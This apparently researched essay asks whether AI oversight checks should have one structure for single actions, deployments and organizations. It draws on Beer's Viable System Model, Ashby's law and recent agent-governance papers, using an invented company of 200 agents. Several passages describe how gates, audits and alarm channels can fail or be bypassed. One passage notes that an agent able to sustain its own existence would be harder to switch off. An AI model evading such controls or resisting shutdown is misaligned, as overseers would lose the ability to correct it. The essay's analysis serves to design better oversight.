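# Should AI oversight have the same structure for single actions, deployments and organizations?

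## What oversight, gates and levels mean

Oversight of an AI system means watching it, judging what it does, and being able to change or stop it. Much of the current interest in oversight comes from AI agents, which *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes as systems that pursue complex goals by taking actions themselves, with people stepping in only occasionally. An agent that writes software, for instance, reads files, edits them and runs commands, often without anyone approving each step. The organization that runs the agent can check it before it acts and before a new version goes into use, and someone can also check the organization.

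Suppose a company has a working check for single actions and now needs a way to approve new releases of its agents and a way to examine its own conduct in running them. A check that works on one payment or one deleted file may not measure anything useful about a release, let alone a company, though reusing it would save work and give staff and auditors one procedure to learn instead of three.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) gives a concrete design for such a check. The agent plans freely but has no authority to carry out certain high-risk actions. To request one, it declares what it intends to do and receives a random identifier. It then collects signed statements from independent services, each confirming one fact and carrying that identifier, and submits them to a central hub. The hub verifies the signatures and refuses the action unless a fixed rule allows it. One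 of the paper's two worked examples is putting new software into production. The rule allows this if the tests passed, the tests cover at least 80% of the code, two people approved, no review comments remain open, and a security scan found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities.

So a release can go through a check built for actions, at least when the thing released is ordinary software. Agents are harder. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, point out that designers can list what classical automation will do, so certifying the program also certifies its behavior. An agent responds to inputs that no test suite lists, and it adapts through memory and context, so the equivalence fails. Salfeld-Nebgen's rule could correctly approve the act of releasing an agent and leave almost open what the agent will do over the following weeks. (Salfeld-Nebgen leaves it to the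 organization to choose the right rule, so this is no objection to the design as a check on actions.)

### Gates, levels and an example company

A gate is a point where something may proceed only after a check has approved it. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026), which models systems of agents on historical forms of government, describes a gate as having a path forward for approval and a path back for revision. The path back can cause failure, because work can be sent back repeatedly until it has used up its budget of steps. A monitor that raises an alarm while the action goes ahead is not a gate, though it may still be good oversight.

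The level of a check is the unit it oversees. The lowest level is a single action, such as sending an email or changing a customer's record. The next is a deployment, which is an AI system released for a given use, with its tools, permissions and users. A model that answers staff questions and the same model with access to the company's bank account are two deployments. The highest level is the organization that builds or runs the systems.

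Checking each of an organization's deployments may not be enough to oversee the organization. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that law on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers instead of to particular models or uses, partly because some risks aren't tied to any model. Their examples are how a developer handles secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders sabotaging its safety-critical systems. Someone could inspect every release and miss failures in either area. Ball and Ramakrishnan write about the few firms at the frontier, but a company that only runs agents has insiders too. *Auditing large language models* (2023) similarly separates governance audits, which examine an organization's processes, from audits of models and applications, which examine performance.

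For illustration, take an invented company that runs 200 agents. Each takes 500 consequential actions a day (paying, sending, deleting, changing a record), which makes 100,000 in all. Twelve reviewers handle 360 cases a day each, or 4,320 together, which is 4.3% of the actions. The company makes two releases a month and reviews itself as an organization once a quarter. It also controls every agent in the system, an arrangement that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "singular governance", so nobody else's agents complicate the picture. If the agents run every day, the quantities look like this:

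| Level | What comes up for decision | How often | Actions until the next decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | One consequential action | 100,000 a day | 1 |
| Deployment | A release | Two a month | About 1.5 million |
| Organization | The company's own conduct | Once a quarter | About 9 million |

### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. In the paper's usage, control happens before or during operation, is part of running the system, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterward or is a matter of policy and governance, and it works by detecting failures, repairing them, or giving people reasons to avoid future ones. The paper calls the two together "supervision", which is roughly what "oversight" means in the broad sense that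 includes the power to stop a system.

Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight matters to the company because its existing check is a control, which operates in real time and blocks actions. They class red-teaming before a release (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as oversight, along with audits and management reviews. Copying the action gate upward therefore puts a control where they would expect oversight. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because they also hold that oversight can prevent harm only if it can use a control. If a red team finds a serious fault, somebody still has to hold back the release to prevent harm. A release review therefore does need a gate, but adding the gate doesn't provide the red-teaming.

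The labels also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector. The inspector oversees the line if the two are treated as separate systems, but is a human inside a control loop if they are treated as one. Manheim and Homewood think this choice can affect how people manage the system in practice, even though nothing in the factory has changed. The company likewise has to decide whether its 12 reviewers are part of each deployment or a separate body watching it. If they are part of it, a release review has to test them along with the agents.

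### Two scales that are easy to confuse

Autonomy is how much a system may decide and do without asking permission. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, divide it into five steps, which they name after the role left to the user:

- An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any time.
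- A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or wants to do something consequential.
- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

The steps on autonomy scales are also called levels, so they can be confused with the levels of action, deployment and organization. Autonomy levels describe how much a system may do alone, while the other levels describe the size of the unit under oversight. A company can run one deployment in which a person approves everything and another in which nobody approves anything, and both are still deployments. A fully autonomous agent still takes single actions, which somebody could check one at a time.

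Greater autonomy also doesn't always mean greater danger. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude rate nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. Anthropic treats the scores as good only for comparison, but that is enough to show that autonomy can be high where risk is low. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five steps and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises. That seems a sensible default, provided autonomy isn't the only factor considered.

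The two scales interact because decisions move from the action gate to the deployment gate as an agent gains autonomy. A user who is a collaborator can settle questions as they come up. An approver sees only the actions on a list, which the user writes before the work starts in Feng and colleagues' example. When the user is an observer, no action waits for approval, so people have to rule out what they don't want in advance, through the tools and permissions they give the agent. The invented company is already close to this last level. Its reviewers can see 4,320 actions a day, so the other 95,680 depend on rules set earlier. Software may well check each of those actions as it arrives, using a test that people chose at release.

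Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate" that would make this decision explicit. A third party would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then apply again. This is a deployment gate, and as the renewal rule shows, it relies on the deployment staying roughly as it was when it was approved. Gardhouse and colleagues find the same assumption in the EU's AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They read the Act as tacitly based on the idea that a boundary can be drawn around a system at deployment and that its risks then stay fairly stable, which they consider brittle for agents that adapt.

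Some evidence suggests that people do stop checking single actions as they grow used to agents. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users also interrupted the agent more often, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between starting and stopping. Among tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic explains this partly by saying that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

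These figures come from one company's products in late 2025 and early 2026, mostly from programming. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the rise may just be people changing a setting they disliked. Users did less checking at the action gate and partly replaced it with watching and interrupting. A user who switches on automatic approval is making a deployment decision, perhaps in a second or two in a settings menu. The data don't show that anyone took more care at the deployment gate to make up for the fewer checks on actions.

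### Three meanings of "identical"

A proposal to give every level an identical structure could mean at least three things, and the arguments for them are quite different.

The weakest is shared functions, where every level has somebody to set limits, observe, decide, intervene and answer for the result, by whatever means. An example is NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (2011), a guide that the US standards agency wrote mainly for federal bodies. Under it, an organization frames its risks (decides what it assumes and how much risk it will tolerate), assesses them, responds to them and monitors them at three tiers: the organization, its business processes and its information systems. The work differs greatly between tiers. Senior leaders set the tolerance for risk and decide what to fund. People responsible for business processes work out what information each process needs and how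 it flows. People responsible for a system select its security controls, test them and seek authorization to run it.

Shared form is stricter because every level must follow the same sequence of steps, though each has its own thresholds, clock, evidence and reviewers. The company might require a declared intention, evidence, a judgment and a record at every level, which could take seconds for a payment, days for a release and weeks for the quarterly review. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Fernandez, 2026) gives a formal version. It defines each layer of governance as a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs, a rule that turns a state and an input into a new state and a decision (allow, escalate or deny), and a function that summarizes the state for others to see. The definition is the same for all four layers, but the clocks differ. Two layers run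 on every request, one on a window of consecutive requests, and one on an epoch made of several windows.

Fernandez argues that no design can merge these layers without losing something, as long as each layer has information about only part of what happens. For example, he shows that if a system divides capacity equally among agents and ignores who controls them, a party that controls *m* of the *N* agents gets *m*/*N* of the capacity. Someone who registers nine of ten agents gets 90%, even though every agent stays within its limit and each individual decision is correct. Detecting this requires a layer that compares agents and has information about who owns them.

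The result is a good reason to keep several layers, but only weak support for a shared form. All four of Fernandez's layers govern agents' actions, and none covers a release or a company. His definition is also so general that almost any program with a memory fits it. *FRACTAL* (2026) is stricter about form. It divides work among teams of AI agents, and every team has the same parts, however deep it sits in the tree. The management theorist Stafford Beer similarly held that every working unit of an organization contains the whole regulatory structure in miniature. But *FRACTAL* coordinates work rather than overseeing it.

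The strongest meaning is a shared mechanism, where every level uses the same rule, software, model or reviewer. The "fractal governance principle" in *The Three-Ring Architecture* (2026) comes close to this. One platform tracks reporting and deviations from targets for each project, ranks the projects, and produces the overview for the board. The stated benefit is that an organization learns to use the platform by governing its own transformation with it. For the invented company, a shared mechanism would mean sending releases and the quarterly review through the same hub that approves payments, or having one AI model judge all three.

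Telukunta and colleagues object to this kind of reuse, which they compare to prescribing "one medicine for four diseases". They divide the field into single agents, groups of agents, teams of people and agents, and automated fleets, and assign each a different science. For teams of people and agents, that science is cybernetics, including W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says that a regulator's range of responses limits what it can control. In one example, which matches the company's size, they argue that you can't infer how a failure would spread among 200 interacting agents from the fact that a guardrail keeps one agent stable. Their objection is strong against a shared mechanism and weaker against a shared form. It barely applies to shared functions, because all four sciences still involve somebody observing a system and correcting it.

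Using the same software at every level more or less forces the same steps, and following the same steps gets roughly the same jobs done, but the reverse doesn't hold. The company may accept that every level needs someone to set limits and answer for the result, and still have no reason to run its quarterly review through the software that approves payments.

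## Writing one template for every level

A company that wants the same functions at every level first needs a list of them. Stafford Beer spent some thirty years on such a list, working in the steel industry and as a consultant to firms and governments. *The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989) calls a system viable if it is "capable of independent existence", and claims that five functions are necessary and together sufficient for this. Beer applied them to people, firms and states. If he was right, the invented company could write one template and fill it in at each level.

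### Beer's five functions

Achterbergh and Vriens (2011), in *Cybernetically sound organizational structures II*, explain the functions with an energy company that produces wind, solar and water power. Beer called each function a "system" and gave it a number:

- System 1, operations, is the work that makes the organization what it is, in this case producing the three kinds of power.
- System 2, coordination, keeps the operating units out of each other's way. The three units share specialists in high-voltage work, and a common schedule stops two of them from booking the same person.
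- System 3, operational management, runs the units as one whole in the present. It hands out money and people, agrees targets and holds the units to account.
- System 3*, the audit channel, lets managers look at a unit directly from time to time, so that they don't depend on its own reports.
- System 4, intelligence, watches the outside world and plans for the future.
- System 5, policy, decides what the organization is for, and settles disputes between the people running the present (System 3) and those planning the future (System 4).

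Beer also described what happens when a function is missing. Without coordination, units fight over resources. Without intelligence, System 5 tends to collapse into System 3, because the people at the top usually got there by running operations and return to the problems they know. He compared such an organization to a cat without a cerebrum, which kicks when prodded but can't plan. The invented company is in some danger of this, because its action gate reacts to each payment but nobody yet has the job of noticing when fraudsters change their methods or deciding whether agents should make payments at all.

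The number five isn't special. Beer conceded that he might have reached a different number if he had divided the work differently, though he insisted that every viable system needs something that fills the role of System 5. The Dutch organization theorist de Sitter, whom Achterbergh and Vriens compare with Beer, uses four functions and treats coordination as part of those four.

### Recursion and the "exact replica"

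According to Beer, the parts that make up System 1 are themselves viable systems, so each has its own five functions, and so do its parts in turn. This is his recursion theorem: in a recursive organization, "any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system". In *The Elemental Organisational Unit*, a seminar transcript, Beer uses national defence as an example. Its operating units are the army, the navy and the air force. The army's operating units are infantry, tanks and artillery, and the infantry divides further into regiments, battalions, companies and platoons. The army is one small box in the diagram of defence, but it fills a whole page when Beer turns to the army itself.

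Beer drew the model so that each operating unit contains a small copy of the whole diagram, and wrote that "the topology of recursion demands an exact replica in each case". Topology here means which boxes there are and which lines connect them, and he immediately explained that he had left one line out of a small copy for lack of room. The remark doesn't cover what happens inside a box. In the seminar he said that his models of IBM and General Motors would be the same "until you look at the close print".

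Beer thought that this sameness saved a great deal of work. Consultants of his day computerized a firm one department at a time, starting over with each, whereas he could build one information model and reuse it at every level. He worked in Chile for President Salvador Allende's government from 1971 to 1973. By his own account, this approach let him bring 75% of the country's "social economy" into one system within two years, across 11 levels. But that system shared software for monitoring, which is very different from using one procedure to approve things.

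### Intervening from above

Beer meant the nesting to be nearly the opposite of a chain of command in which each level approves what the level below does. In the seminar he argued that a manager who tries to control everything must fail, because a process always has more possible states than its management has responses (an application of Ashby's law). He thought most processes run themselves if left alone, so managers should ask for early signs of instability instead of routine results. He admired a president of Uruguay who asked for daily figures on bus tickets, milk and electricity, and who knew from the electricity figures, some nine months before the newspapers did, that the economy was recovering.

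The rule for intervening is correspondingly strict. *A Test of the Viable System Model* (Schwaninger and Scheef, 2016) describes a unit and the management above it as normally negotiating goals and resources and then accounting for them, with management intervening only if the cohesion of the whole organization is threatened. But a unit always loses some freedom when it joins a larger whole. Beer wrote that autonomy "does not mean zero interference", and he mocked buyers of companies who promise a new subsidiary that nothing will change.

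A gate that holds every payment until someone higher up approves it is therefore a poor copy of Beer's structure. Under his rule, the people who run the payments deployment would set its limits and handle ordinary cases. The company would step in if, for example, the deployment used up cash that other deployments needed. But protecting cohesion is too narrow a reason for oversight, because a deployment could overcharge customers for years without disrupting the rest of the company. Beer's test counts harm to outsiders only if it endangers the organization, so a company that borrows his template has to add harm to others as a separate reason to intervene.

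Beer did provide one route around the hierarchy, the algedonic channel, whose name comes from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Graves (2018), in *Pervasives and the VSM algedonic link*, gives the example of a stop-the-line signal in a factory. He adds that standard diagrams often omit the channel, which can leave serious gaps in a design. In the definition he quotes, an alarm passes up from level to level when performance fails or exceeds capability, typically after a timeout. The second condition is easy to forget, but it matters because an agent that clears a month of customer disputes overnight may have found a shortcut that nobody intended.

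Telukunta and colleagues describe a more direct version for AI agents, in which the most severe alerts skip every tier and page the accountable executive, because bad news gets softened as it passes up the tiers. Suppose a reviewer at the hypothetical company notices agents paying a supplier that doesn't exist. Under the version with timeouts, the payments manager gets the alarm first, and the head of operations gets it only if the manager doesn't respond. That spares senior people most false alarms, but it fails if the manager quickly dismisses the alarm or made up the supplier.

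### The template filled in

Here is how the company might complete the template for itself and for one deployment, the agents that pay its suppliers:

| Function | The company | The payments deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | All its deployments, with the staff who run them | Agents that match invoices to orders and send payments |
| Coordination | A rule that stops two deployments from changing the same record at once | A queue that stops two agents from paying the same invoice |
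| Operational management | A head of operations who divides money, permissions and reviewers among deployments | A manager who sets payment limits and decides which cases reviewers see |
| Audit | Unannounced inspections of a deployment's logs | Comparing a sample of payments with bank statements |
| Intelligence | Staff who follow new laws, models and attacks | Someone who follows new kinds of invoice fraud |
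| Policy | A board that decides what the company won't hand over to agents | An owner who decides what the deployment is for and when to retire it |

The exercise is useful because most companies would probably find a cell or two they can't fill. But the company's three checks belong in different rows. The payment gate is part of operational management, since it enforces limits on work under way. A release changes the deployment, so the decision needs people who know how the agents perform now (System 3), people who know what the new version is likely to face (System 4), and someone to settle any disagreement (System 5). The quarterly review is mainly an audit, but the board also considers whether the company should be running these agents at all.

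A company could therefore follow Beer exactly, using the same rows at both levels, and still have three checks that do different jobs. If it instead copied the payment gate upward, it would add operational management but no audit, intelligence or policy.

### Can an agent or an action be a viable system?

The table has no column for a single action because Beer's theorem covers only systems capable of independent existence. Schwaninger and Scheef narrow it further, holding that a unit replicates the whole only insofar as it produces the organization's work, which excludes units that service or support that work. A payment hub or a release board is a support function, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to contain five functions or to be copied at another level.

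A deployment probably qualifies if the people who run it count as part of it. It has a task, a budget and an owner, and the company could in principle sell it as a going concern.

An agent by itself is a harder case. It depends on its operator for computing power, credentials and the model it runs on, but dependence doesn't rule out its being a viable system. Beer called an eight-month foetus the classic example of a viable system, and didn't think an astronaut's need for a space suit counted against the theory. He also allowed that viable systems might be entirely inanimate, such as computer networks, but in the seminar he said that the levels always end in actual people: "You don't have organisations of computers." These statements are hard to reconcile, and he made both before today's kind of agent existed. System 5 gives a better reason for doubt, because the operator decides what a payments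 agent is for and can change that at any time.

It's also unclear that the company should want its agents to qualify. An agent that can maintain a separate existence is likely to be harder to switch off, and oversight includes the power to switch it off. Giving an agent the functions it lacks, especially deciding its own purpose, would work against that power. Telukunta and colleagues use Beer's recursion for AI but stop it at the human team, which seems like the right place. Each team runs a complete oversight loop for the agents it owns, within limits the enterprise sets.

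A single action doesn't qualify on any reading. A payment, for example, is an event, and once it is over there is nothing left to maintain. It can't monitor its surroundings or set its own purpose, so the deployment has to do both. Even if the theorem is true, it covers only the relation between the company and its deployments, not single actions, which are the one level where the company already has a working check.

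### Functions and the structures that perform them

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't require identical gates. Achterbergh and Vriens call Beer's model "functional", meaning that it lists the effects a system must produce and leaves open what produces them. A chair, defined this way, is anything that lets someone sit comfortably, and many different objects fit that definition. Similarly, an organism and an organization both have to coordinate their parts, but do so by quite different means.

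Achterbergh and Vriens conclude from this that someone who uses the model to find a fault still needs other knowledge to repair it. If two units keep booking the same specialist, someone using the model can identify a failure of coordination, but the cause could be that nobody is responsible for coordinating, that the person responsible is incompetent, or that the scheduling software is bad. Similarly, a company might discover from the template that nobody audits its releases, but it would still have to design the audit.

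The eleven rules in the second appendix of Beer's paper support this reading. They are two aphorisms, four principles, one theorem, three axioms and a law. According to the aphorisms, one can understand what a "black box" does, and calculate how many states it might produce, without opening it. The principles are mostly about communication. For example, a channel must be able to carry more information in a given time than its source generates, and whatever translates a message at a boundary must preserve the distinctions in it. The axioms require balances, such as one between the capacity that an organization devotes to the present and the capacity it devotes to the future.

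Only the recursion theorem and the last rule, the "law of cohesion", relate one level to another. Under this law, the variety (roughly, the number of distinguishable states) that higher management can reach in the operating units equals the variety that the units' own managements deal with. None of the eleven rules specifies a sequence of steps, a threshold or a form of approval, so a company could satisfy them all with a software rule for payments, a two-week trial for releases and a visiting inspector for the company as a whole.

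### FRACTAL: one proof for every depth

If every part of a system works the same way, engineers can prove something about one part and rely on it everywhere. Beer's theorem doesn't supply this reason for identical structure. *FRACTAL*, Ohad Dan and Abhinav Taliyan's design for planning with teams of AI agents, makes this case. It is the clearest modern argument for using one form throughout, though it doesn't draw on Beer or deal with oversight.

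Each team, or node, has five parts. An orchestrator runs the discussion. An ensemble of three to five AI "personas" makes proposals and criticizes them. A ledger holds established facts, constraints, risks and rejected options. A decision maker chooses a course and passes subgoals to child nodes. A "meta-observer" records what happens but can't act. Each child gets a contract with its subgoal, numerical limits, an expiry date, guardrails, permitted tools, conditions for escalating, and a list of observations that would show that the contract's premises are false. Nodes may differ in their personas, prompts, tools and clock speed, but they all have the same five parts and follow the same protocol.

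One result compares how many tokens (units of text) a node and an open debate use. In a node, *k* personas each make one proposal in each of *r* rounds, at *P* tokens per proposal. Then *m* evaluators make *c* critiques each, at *S* tokens per critique, and the final decision takes *D* tokens. The total is *rkP* + *mcS* + *D*, which grows linearly with *k*. In an open debate, the personas make the same proposals, but every pair also exchanges responses in each round, at *S* tokens per pair. The total is *rkP* + *rSk*(*k* − 1)/2, which grows with the square of *k*. With five personas, three rounds, two evaluators, three critiques each and token counts chosen for illustration, a node uses 9,800 tokens and a debate uses 16,500.

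But the first formula seems to contain a mistake. *FRACTAL* has each evaluator write three critiques of every proposal, while the formula includes only three critiques per evaluator in total. With five proposals, the critiques use 9,000 tokens instead of 1,800, and the node uses 17,000, slightly more than the debate instead of less. Token use still grows in proportion to *k*, so the general result holds. The mistake affects every node at every depth because they all follow the same protocol. Similarly, a company that used the same gate at three levels would repeat any fault in it at all three.

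A theorem that holds at every depth can also give very different numbers there. Another result gives the chance that at least four of five personas agree within three rounds. If each agrees with probability 0.7, the chance is about 90%. If the probability is 0.5, the same formula gives 46%. People probably agree more readily about whether an invoice matches an order than about whether a company runs its agents responsibly, so one theorem could describe a dependable gate at one level and roughly a coin toss at another. (The formula also assumes that each round is independent, which *FRACTAL* admits is false in practice, partly because the personas share training data and a ledger.)

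Uniformity also adds overhead, since even a simple subgoal needs a full node. At 9,800 tokens per node, sending all 100,000 of the company's daily actions through such nodes would take 980 million tokens a day, while two releases a month would use very few. But *FRACTAL*'s recursion, like Beer's, stops short of the lowest level. It ends when a goal has shrunk to an atomic action, and there is no node inside an action.

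The design's upward channel would cause the most trouble for oversight. A parent sends the contract down once, sibling nodes never communicate, and in normal operation children send nothing back up. Each child tracks a level of concern about its parent's assumptions. At each step, it multiplies the old level by (1 − *λ*) and adds *λ* times the latest evidence, which lies between 0 and 1. It signals a concern when the level passes one threshold and a breach when it passes a higher one. With *λ* at 0.2, thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, and evidence of 1 at every step, the child signals a concern at the second step and a breach at the fifth. If each step were one of the company's quarterly reviews, the breach signal would take 15 months.

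Anything a child learns that doesn't trigger one of these signals is lost when the child finishes, which *FRACTAL* acknowledges as a limitation. This loss may be tolerable in planning, but a release review depends on reports of the many small oddities that never stopped a payment. Beer's template has more channels, with coordination between siblings, audits from above and an alarm that can bypass the immediate superior.

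*FRACTAL* presents no performance data. Its worked examples are hypothetical, and it leaves any comparison with a single agent or an open debate to future work. The case for using the same structure at every level therefore rests on the proofs alone.

### CASE: a different science for each scale

Telukunta and colleagues took the opposite view in August 2026. They want a separate science for each scale because each fails in its own way. A single agent drifts from its task, agents in a group pass errors to one another, human supervisors receive more than they can absorb, and a large fleet can get worse without anyone noticing.

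They also use a formula to explain why checking single agents isn't enough. The risk of a group is the sum of its members' risks, plus a term for each interacting pair and terms for larger combinations. The invented company's 200 agents form 19,900 pairs. A check that examines each agent separately covers only the 200 individual terms, however strict it is. Two agents might each be safe alone but dangerous together, for instance if one writes a false note in a shared file and the other acts on it.

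The right measure also changes with the level. For a single agent, Telukunta and colleagues borrow from control theory and ask whether an observer can see the states in which the agent goes wrong, and whether an operator can return it to a safe one. For a group, they ask how many further failures each failure causes on average, which should be less than one. For a fleet, they set an error budget. If the company required 99.9% of its 100,000 daily actions to be correct, the budget would be 100 errors a day, and agents would lose autonomy as they used it up. No single score could replace these three measures, and a gate built for one of them would not work for the others.

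This conflicts with *FRACTAL* less than it seems to, because the two are mostly about different properties. *FRACTAL*'s theorems are about the oversight procedure, including the resources it uses, when it stops and how deep it goes. Telukunta and colleagues focus on whether the things being checked are safe. A company could prove once that all its gates reach a decision within a fixed number of steps and keep a record, and the proof would hold wherever it used the same procedure. It couldn't prove in the same way that what passes the gates is harmless, since that depends on what the gates let through and how those things interact.

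The CASE thesis also supports less separation than its slogan suggests. All four layers concern running agents, and none covers the company's own conduct, so they don't correspond to actions, deployments and organizations. The incidents that Telukunta and colleagues collected often involve several layers at once, which is a better argument for covering every layer than for giving each its own science.

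### What the survey evidence supports

Schwaninger and Scheef are among the few who have looked beyond single cases to test whether organizations with Beer's functions do better. They surveyed people at a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria, most of them senior managers, and got 261 usable questionnaires out of 349 complete ones. Forty questions measured how well developed each function was in the respondent's company or division. The answers didn't distinguish auditing from operational management, so they treated the two as one function.

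A survey at one moment can't show whether an organization survives, so Schwaninger and Scheef used its culture as a proxy. Respondents placed their organization on scales such as open to closed, learning to nonlearning and modest to arrogant. Together with the firm's age and size, the five functions accounted for a little under half of the variation in culture (R² = 0.485). Operations, coordination, intelligence and policy each had a significant positive association with culture, but the coefficient for operational management was slightly negative overall and significantly negative among the 80 firms with fewer than 50 people.

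That result is awkward for anyone who wants to base oversight on Beer's model, because most of what people call oversight belongs to operational management, which here includes auditing. Schwaninger and Scheef suggest that companies now do this work through teams and networks that their questions missed. They may be right, but they have no separate evidence for it. They also predicted that organizations with some strong and some weak functions would do worse, but found no significant effect.

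The positive results should also be discounted somewhat. The same person rated both the functions and the culture, so a manager pleased with the firm may have rated everything highly. Some questions overlap, since "shared values" counts toward coordination and a coherent culture counts toward viability. Three financial measures gave inconclusive results. Every organization in the sample still existed, so the survey had no failed ones to compare them with. Schwaninger and Scheef also know of no published report of the model being applied unsuccessfully, but its users may choose not to publish failures.

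None of the eight hypotheses concerned recursion. Respondents could answer for a whole company or for one division, but nobody examined a company together with its own divisions to see whether the functions recurred and whether that made a difference. The survey moderately supports four items on Beer's list but provides no support for the claim that the list must repeat at every level.

### The charge of domination

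Werner Ulrich made a different kind of objection in 1983. As Schwaninger and Scheef summarize it, he saw in the model a "cybernetic logic" that creates inhuman conditions and leaves people incapacitated and dominated. *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?* notes that many critics have thought the model hostile to freedom, pointing especially to its use in Chile. The paper argues that freedom has at least three logically independent determinants. If so, a management system could increase freedom in one respect while reducing it in another.

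Beer replied to the complaint that people have free will by saying that they accept constraints when they take on a role, and that anyone who finds the system oppressive can leave, usually without affecting it. This is unlikely to reassure someone who can't afford to leave, and it seems to confirm that people are replaceable parts in the model. His story about Chile is a better answer. Beer had thought of Allende as System 5, but Allende told him that System 5 was the people. Beer added that a gang of thugs can also take over a presidency, as happened in 1973.

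Swann reads the model in the opposite way to Ulrich, and in *Towards an anarchist cybernetics* looks to Beer's ideas on self-organization for ways of organizing that maximize individual and collective autonomy. Schwaninger and Scheef set Ulrich's critique aside because they consider it deductive and often normative, and therefore outside the scope of an empirical test. They refer to longer replies that Schwaninger and Jackson published elsewhere.

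Such opposite readings are possible because the model requires someone to perform each function but doesn't specify who. The same diagram could describe a democracy or a junta. Ulrich seems wrong if he meant that the model requires domination, but he seems right to worry, because filling in the model correctly does nothing to prevent domination. At the invented company, executives could write the policy, run the quarterly review and receive the alarms. Every row of the template would be full, but a reviewer who thought the agents were cheating customers could tell only the people who profit from it.

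## Calculating whether each check has enough capacity

A company can fill every cell of Beer's template and still give people jobs they can't do. Suppose the invented company's 12 reviewers can only approve or refuse each action they see. Whether those two responses are enough depends on what can go wrong and what each problem needs. Ashby's law of requisite variety gives a way to calculate when there are too few responses. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1991), first published in 1958, applies the law to large systems.

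### Ashby's law

Ashby pictured regulation as a game played using a table. Each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and the cell where they meet holds the outcome. The disturbance comes first, then the regulator sees it and chooses a response.

Suppose every invoice that reaches a reviewer overcharges the company by one of 16 amounts, from €1 to €16. The reviewer can see the amount but has only two responses: pay in full or deduct €1. The outcome is the amount overpaid:

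| Overcharge | Pay in full | Deduct €1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €1 | €1 | €0 |
| €2 | €2 | €1 |
| €3 | €3 | €2 |
| €4 | €4 | €3 |
| … | … | … |
| €16 | €16 | €15 |

A reviewer who always pays in full produces 16 different outcomes. The reviewer can reduce these to eight by paying odd-numbered overcharges in full and deducting €1 from even-numbered ones. Overcharges of €1 and €2 then both result in a payment of €1, and the possible payments are €1, €3, €5 and so on to €15.

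No strategy can leave fewer than eight outcomes. For example, an overpayment of €3 appears only once in each of the two columns, so it can be the outcome for at most two of the 16 overcharges. The same is true of every other amount, so the 16 overcharges must leave at least eight outcomes. In general, with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, at least *r*/*c* outcomes remain. Measured in bits (logarithms to base 2), the variety is 4 for the disturbances, 1 for the responses and at least 4 − 1 = 3 for the outcomes. Reducing the outcomes to one would take 16 responses.

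A strategy that leaves fewer outcomes can still overpay by more. Over one invoice of each kind, the strategy with eight outcomes overpays by €128 in total, while always deducting €1 leaves 16 outcomes but overpays by only €120. A reviewer who had all 16 deductions available could still choose the wrong ones. So we can use Ashby's law to rule out a check, but not to show that it will work.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law of requisite variety "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may cause designers to miss options. Beer had already answered people who found it tautologous by saying that "all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong". The law is a theorem about tables, so no experiment could refute it. Dewhurst's practical warning still applies, because someone has to check whether a real problem has the kind of table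 that the theorem covers. In AI oversight, refusal is the option that a designer could most easily miss.

### Where refusal is safe

The proof assumes that a given response leads to different outcomes for different disturbances. That assumption fails if the table has a third column, "return the invoice unpaid", because the overpayment in that column is €0 in all 16 rows. A reviewer with this one response can therefore reduce 16 disturbances to one outcome.

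Ashby extended the law to cover such cases. If an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, then at least *r*/(*kc*) outcomes remain. With 16 rows, three columns and *k* = 16, the minimum is one third of an outcome, which is no constraint. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, makes the same adjustment in bits by subtracting a constant *K* for "buffering", meaning variety that disappears without any choice by the regulator.

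An approve-or-refuse gate can therefore be enough against any number of different bad requests, provided that refusal is safe in every case. For example, refusal stops every kind of fraudulent payment. To approve legitimate payments as well, the gate needs enough information to tell them from fraudulent ones, but it doesn't need any responses beyond approving and refusing.

*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso, 2015) illustrates the law with a driver who brakes when someone steps into the road and switches on the wipers when it rains. In an empty car park, the driver could deal with both by stopping. On a motorway, stopping is dangerous, so the driver needs a separate response to each.

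Refusing a single action usually does little harm. If the gate refuses a payment, the supplier waits and the company can pay tomorrow. But refusing can sometimes do more harm than approving, for example when an agent has taken money out of one account and not yet put it into another, or when it is trying to lock out an intruder. The gate therefore needs at least one more response, such as reversing the half-finished transfer.

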